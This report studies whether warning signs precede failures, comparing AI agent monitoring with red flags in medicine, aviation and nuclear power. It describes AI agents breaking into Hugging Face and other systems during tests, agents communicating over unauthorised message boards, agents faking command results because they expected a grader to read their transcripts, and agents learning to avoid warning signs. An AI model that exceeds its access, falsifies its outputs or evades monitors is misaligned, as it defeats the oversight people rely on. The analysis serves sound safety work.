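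The search found three break-ins in 141,000 runs, which suggests a rate of roughly one in 47,000 if each was a single run and the search missed none. A monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have raised about 141 false alarms across those runs, alongside at most three real ones. Reviewing them all would have been manageable, and well worth the effort to find the break-ins months earlier.

Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Sabin reports that Meta and Anthropic made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted other developers to search their records, or made it easier for them to admit what they already knew. Either way, the cluster of disclosures doesn't show that break-ins became more common that summer.

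### What a few disclosed cases can show

The Hugging Face breach is well documented, and it is enough to show that a serious AI failure can come with weeks of warning and that people can see the warning without acting on it. Other companies that run agents in a similar way can also learn from the steps that failed at OpenAI. But we can't estimate from one case how often warnings precede harm, or how often a warning like the one of 27 June turns out to be real.

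To answer the second question, we would need to count the warnings that led to nothing. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised 300 similar alerts during hacking tests that year, and only one had come before a breach. A rule to stop the test at every alert would have caused 299 unnecessary stops. If the tool had raised only three such alerts, the rule would have been an easy choice. OpenAI didn't give the number of alerts in either of its two accounts of the incident.

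Stopping the test of 27 June might not have prevented the breach either, since the pause in early July didn't. To prevent it, staff would probably have had to recognise a pattern of behaviour across several runs and keep testing paused until they had dealt with it.

Companies also have different reasons to publish different kinds of case:

- A break-in with an outside victim is hard to keep secret. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced its role.
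- An escape that monitors catch within minutes reflects well on the company's safeguards.
- A warning that staff ignored, and that led to no harm, is embarrassing to publish and easy to leave out.

The public record therefore probably contains too many harmful breaches and successful catches, and too few false alarms and near misses. Outside pressure affects how much detail companies provide, and few people will call for a report on a test that ended without harm. Three days after OpenAI announced its role in one incident, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller account. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report and published one five weeks after the announcement.

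Hindsight also makes warnings look more common, because investigators search months of records for anything unusual after a breach but rarely search as hard after a test that ended harmlessly.

The wiki takeover and the Hugging Face breach may share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than two unrelated failures would be. Both involved OpenAI's agents, and researchers told METR that the models behind the breach had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR notes that other companies' agents have used such boards too, which is a better reason than these two cases to put unauthorised communication between agents on a list of warning signs.

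Developers could fill much of this gap by publishing a few monthly figures: the number of alerts at each severity level, the share that led to a pause, the typical time from alert to pause, and the number of failures discovered later that no alert had preceded. Outsiders could then begin to estimate how many alerts are real and how many failures the monitoring misses, without seeing any details that would help an attacker.

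## Studies of checklists and alarms in medicine, aviation and nuclear power

AI companies have disclosed too few incidents for anyone to work out how often warning signs fail. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power have used red flags for decades, and researchers and official investigators in those fields have examined whether the flags detect the failures they are meant to and whether people respond to the warnings.

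### Judging medical AI from its paperwork

PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool, is a checklist for spotting bad prediction tools, which a hospital could use before buying one. Reviewers examine how a model's developers chose their patients, defined the outcome and did the statistics, then rate the risk that the published accuracy is misleading. In *Large-scale validation of the Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool*, Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether a bad rating predicts poor performance on new patients.

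In the full results, published in 2021, models rated at high risk of bias lost more of their ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. However, nearly all the models received that rating. A hospital comparing five models would probably find all five flagged, so the checklist would seldom help it choose. The checklist is more useful for identifying the rare model that passes.

Missing clinical evidence is a simpler sign to check. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but doesn't require a prospective test on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the recall records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in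 November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Their products may also have more users, who notice more faults. A recall requires someone to find the problem, so a bad device that few people use may never be recalled.

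A later study made the link between recalls and missing evidence look weaker. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical study (7.8%), 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%), and 13 of the 180 whose records didn't show whether a study existed (7.2%).

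Much of the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for other features, such as whether the software came with its own hardware. For a typical device, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the ranges were wide and overlapped heavily. Missing information raised the recall rate by an estimated 39%, but the 95% interval ran from a 16% decrease to a 252% increase. Both studies used the FDA's list of AI devices, so they are not independent.

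Even on the unadjusted figures, the lack of a clinical study is a mediocre red flag. Among the 723 devices with a clear record, a hospital that refused every device known to lack a study would have avoided 17 of the 30 that manufacturers later recalled, but it would also have turned away 201 that weren't recalled. It would be more sensible to buy a device without a study on the condition that it first runs silently on the hospital's own patients.

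Reports from users and manufacturers appear to be a stronger sign. Manufacturers recalled 21 of the 77 devices (27%) that appeared in an American database of adverse events or in European safety notices, compared with 22 of the other 826 (2.7%). But some of those notices may have announced the recall itself, so the difference may exaggerate how much warning a hospital would have had. About half of the recalled devices appeared in neither source.

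Recalls are also a poor measure of whether a device helps patients, since a device can avoid recall for years without improving anyone's health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that almost none of the cleared devices have been tested for this benefit.

### How the weakness of Epic's sepsis model came to light

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating it early saves lives. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, added a model to warn staff which patients were at risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues compared the model's predictions with what happened to patients. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that they found an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model flagged 33% of the patients who had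 sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value). It performed worse than earlier reports had suggested.

At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would flag 33, miss 67 and give staff about 242 false alarms. Researchers found this weakness by checking the predictions against outcomes, which any hospital with the model could have done. Hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without such a check, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026).

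The 2021 result did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first model produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good. A hospital that relied on another hospital's result could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would work on its own patients.

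Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays across four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but the positive predictive value was still low, there were many alerts, and performance varied considerably between institutions. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and find ways to silence some of the alerts.

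Part of the disagreement about such models comes from how researchers score them. Many studies score each patient once, for example by the highest risk the model assigned during the stay, while others score every prediction. Suppose a model makes a prediction every hour for five days, 120 in all, and each has a 0.5% chance of being a false alarm. If the errors were independent, 45% of patients without sepsis would have at least one false alarm. Hourly predictions for the same patient tend to agree, so the real share would be lower, but it could still be far above 0.5%.

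The same problem affects monitors for AI agents. A vendor can truthfully report a tiny false-alarm rate per action even when a large share of long runs set off a false alarm. The rates of two monitors are comparable only if both use the same unit.

### Red flags for serious disease in back pain

Doctors use the term "red flag" for signs that back pain may have a serious cause, such as cancer, a fracture or an infection. These causes are uncommon and doctors don't want to scan everyone with back pain, but guidelines disagree about which signs matter. A 2016 review of 16 guidelines found 46 different red flags, according to *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care*.

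*Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* (2025) collects measurements of how well some of these signs detect cancer. The table applies its figures to 10,000 imaginary patients with back pain, 20 of whom have cancer in the spine.

| Red flag | Flagged among 20 with cancer | Flagged among 9,980 without | Chance that a flagged patient has cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age over 50 | 14 | 6,727 | 0.2% |
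| Previous cancer | 6 | 439 | 1.4% |
| Unexplained weight loss | 2 | 439 | 0.4% |
| Previous cancer and weight loss together | 0 or 1 | 20 | About 2% |
| Any of four signs: the three above, or no improvement with treatment | 20 | 3,992 | 0.5% |

Age over 50 is almost worthless by itself as a sign of cancer, given that 0.2% of all the patients have it. A history of cancer is a much better sign, but 14 of the 20 patients with cancer have no such history. Requiring two signs together removes nearly all the false alarms but also misses nearly all the real cases. Accepting any one of four signs catches everyone with cancer but also flags 40% of the people without it.

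The figures in the table come from different studies, and the patients in the first and last rows evidently differed. In the same population, a rule that flags everyone over 50 must flag at least as many people as age over 50 does alone, yet here it flags far fewer. A sign's sensitivity and false-alarm rate depend on the population, so a company shouldn't assume that another company's figures will apply to its own systems.

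*When Is Imaging Appropriate for a Patient With Low Back Pain?* cites a 2017 review in which only two of seven warning signs, previous cancer and the doctor's own strong suspicion, had acceptable accuracy for detecting cancer. The result for doctors' suspicion gives some support for letting staff raise a flag on judgement alone, although an experienced doctor has seen many more cases of back pain than anyone has seen of misbehaving AI agents.

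The same article cites an analysis of 31 studies covering 1.2 million patients, in which about 66% of patients with red flags did not get appropriate imaging. Some of those omissions must have delayed a diagnosis. But when a typical flag is wrong at least 98% of the time, doctors who ignore it will nearly always seem to have been right. People who work with a long list of plausible signs can therefore learn to ignore the few good ones too.

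### Emergency teams that nobody calls

Many hospitals have a medical emergency team, a group with intensive-care skills that ward staff can call when a patient's pulse, breathing or blood pressure crosses a set limit. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first in 1989. Until then, according to *Rapid response systems*, nurses had recorded signs of deterioration but lacked the training and authority to act on them. The team was meant to supply both, so it closely resembles a red-flag protocol.

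The MERIT trial tested the idea in 23 Australian hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned some to introduce a team with written calling criteria and others to continue as before, then compared unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care. They found no significant benefit. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the plan for a later trial, identifies three reasons for doubt about the criteria:

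- Fewer than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care had met them.
- Nobody knows how many patients met them and came to no harm, so the trial can't give a false-alarm rate.
- Staff referred about 90% of patients who met them to intensive-care teams in both groups of hospitals, so the new rule may have changed little.

*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* points out that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from emergency teams, because it included so few hospitals and they varied so much. The trial hospitals had only four months to prepare, and their staff made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions. At the hospital in the surgical study, staff prepared for 12 months and made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, and long-term deaths fell. But that was one hospital, and other changes there could have contributed.

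*Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* explains that a rapid response call can fail to happen because nobody takes the measurement, records it or acts on it. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* (2015) counted what happened after staff had recorded a measurement. The hospital charts it studied had three tiers, with milder responses for milder abnormalities.

| Required response | Times a limit was crossed | Limit already changed for that patient | Calls made | Share of the rest with no call |
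|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team | 285 | 120 | 99 | 40% |
| Multidisciplinary team | 825 | 314 | 180 | 65% |
| Nurse | 2,330 | 624 | 383 | 78% |

Staff skipped required responses more often the milder they were. This is a problem for any graded system, including the traffic-light test that bank regulators use, because an early stage gives no protection if people treat it as optional. An AI protocol with a "watch" level should include a check that the monitoring is being done.

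Staff had also changed the limit beforehand in 42% of the cases at the emergency level. That may be sensible for a patient whose blood pressure is always low, but it can also be a way to switch off an alarm without openly doing so, and the table doesn't show which cases were which.

Other studies have found lower failure rates. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found that staff had not followed the calling criteria properly in 22.1% of 285 activations at a Portuguese hospital. Their sample included only patients for whom someone eventually called the team, so it left out the worst failures, in which nobody called. A company that measures its response times only on escalated alerts will overstate its performance in the same way.

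### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

An aircraft coming in to land should be on the right path at the right speed by the time it descends to a set height. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and airline policy generally requires the pilots to climb away and try again (a go-around). The threshold and the required action are clear, and the pilots' lives are at stake.

Pilots almost never comply with the rule to abandon a landing and go around when an approach is unstable. About 96% of approaches are stable, and pilots go around in only about 3% of the unstable ones, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). In a million approaches, that means about 40,000 unstable ones, 1,200 go-arounds and 38,800 landings against the rules.

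In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) surveyed pilots and managers worldwide to find out why crews continue unstable approaches instead of going around. Pilots thought the criteria for going around were unrealistic for everyday flying. Managers were generally disengaged and thought the risk was low. The industry had come to accept non-compliance as normal, which was easy because nearly every unstable approach ends in a safe landing.

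Unstable approaches are still a strong warning sign. They preceded just under half of the landings in which an aircraft ran off the runway. If 4% of approaches were unstable throughout the 16 years of accidents in that analysis, an unstable approach was roughly 20 times as likely as a stable one to end with the aircraft running off the runway. The rest of these accidents followed fully stable approaches and went wrong only during the landing, so this sign would have missed them.

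Blajev and Curtis estimate that a decision to go around could have prevented 83% of these runway accidents, including some where the trouble began late. They also estimate that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all aviation accidents. They appear to have calculated this as 83% of the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing. If so, the estimate depends on going around preventing other kinds of approach and landing accident as well as it prevents running off the runway, which they don't show.

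Full compliance would create risks of its own. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. At that rate, 38,800 more go-arounds would produce about 3,900 more such outcomes, although pilots might perform the manoeuvre better with more practice. Blajev and Curtis concluded that the existing guidance may require go-arounds from some approaches with very little risk. They proposed new criteria, to be tested in operation before the industry adopted them.

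They also recommended automatic alerts in the cockpit, targets for compliance, and a follow-up without punishment after every landing from an unstable approach. AI developers could easily copy the last two. A developer with a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute pause should count how often staff follow it and ask why when they don't. If staff ignore it 97% of the time, the company needs to find out whether the threshold is wrong or nobody is enforcing it.

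### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

In April 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began rating reactors by colour. Green means acceptable performance, while white, yellow and red mean increasingly serious problems. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio received only green ratings until March 2002, when its owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

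Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the reactor's coolant. The lining was not designed for this. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

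One of the coloured indicators measured coolant leaks. The plant's limit for leaks of unknown origin was 1 gallon a minute, and the indicator stayed green up to half of that. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak that caused the hole at about 0.025 gallons a minute, a twentieth of the amount needed to change the colour.

The plant's own past leak rates would have been a better guide. Total leakage of unknown origin was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998. From mid-1999 it varied between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times the old level. If the threshold had been double the plant's normal rate, leakage would have stayed above it for more than two years. Someone would have had to keep looking for the source, although the threshold would not have identified it as the lid.

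The indicator might have changed colour if the NRC had introduced it sooner. Leakage reached 0.8 gallons a minute before a repair in 1999, enough for a white rating and an extra inspection, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. But a faulty valve accounted for most of that leakage, so inspectors could have confirmed the repair and ended the inspection there.

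Other signs were much easier to see:

- Staff had to clean acid deposits off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before that, the coolers had seldom needed cleaning.
- Filters in the radiation monitors, which used to last a month, clogged so quickly that by May 1999 staff planned to replace each one every other day.
- The filters contained rust, so steel was corroding somewhere.
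- Three inspections of the lid in a row, in 1996, 1998 and 2000, found acid deposits on it.

The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew most or all of this by the spring of 2000, but nobody connected the signs. Each sign had an explanation. For example, plant staff blamed leaking flanges for the clogged filters, and many still did after a 1999 inspection found no flange leaks. A rule for combining moderate signs, like the one the EU uses for computer failures at banks, might have forced a review, but only if the list had included filter changes.

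The rating system also made the signs harder to notice. Under the new process, inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance, so they stopped reporting leaks below the limit. The NRC regarded the plant as a "good performer", which meant fewer inspections and less discussion of its problems. A green rating can persist because it reduces the scrutiny that might reveal problems. AI developers run the same risk if they monitor a model less closely because it has raised few alerts.

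The NRC had another chance to act in the autumn of 2001, when it drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down after other plants had found cracks in similar parts. It then let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Officials thought they needed more direct proof of a leak, but they could get it only by shutting down the reactor and looking. GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, as written, avoids this problem because staff must prove that an alert is false in order to continue.

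In response to the discovery, the NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and improved its inspectors' training. Its senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2004, however, GAO judged that the NRC's process was still inadequate for detecting early signs of deteriorating safety. The NRC disagreed that it needed more ways to detect them.

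### What carries over to AI

The findings about people apply best to AI systems. Nurses, pilots and nuclear inspectors saw warning signs and carried on, much as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. Their reasons were ordinary, such as a plausible explanation, a schedule to keep or many earlier signs that had come to nothing. People who supervise AI systems have the same reasons to carry on, and nothing about the technology makes them more likely to act.

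These error rates don't carry over to AI systems, so a developer has to measure its monitors' error rates on its own systems. Even within medicine, the accuracy of a warning sign for back pain changes from one group of patients to another, and Epic's first model ranged from useless to good depending on the hospital.

The comparison is close for ordinary deployed tools, and sometimes exact, since Epic's model is one. Many hospitals use the same product on similar patients, and they broadly agree on what counts as a death or a case of sepsis. Frontier developers have far fewer comparable cases and no agreed outcome to count. For example, California's figure of 80 incidents at OpenAI is disputed.

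Frontier AI models also change faster than reactors. The chemistry of steel corrosion stays the same, so a lesson learned at one reactor remains useful for decades. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the median time from a device's authorisation to its recall was 458 days. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra within months. A study that followed a frontier model for as long as Ren and colleagues followed devices could describe a system that nobody uses any more. Epic caused a milder version of this problem when it replaced its sepsis model.

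In medicine and nuclear power, the underlying danger usually stays the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. A tumour, for example, doesn't behave differently because a doctor is looking for it. People do react to monitoring, as the changed limits on the hospital charts may illustrate. But AI models often recognise when someone is testing them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face faked some of their command results because they believed a grader would read their transcripts. A warning sign that worked last year may therefore stop working because an AI agent has learned to avoid producing it.

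AI developers have some advantages over the other fields. They can replay an agent's records, plant faults and run the same task a thousand times, whereas a hospital can't rerun a patient's illness with a different alarm. They can also run larger trials than MERIT, which compared only 23 hospitals. A company could randomly assign thousands of routine agent runs to one of two alert thresholds and measure how quickly staff respond under each.
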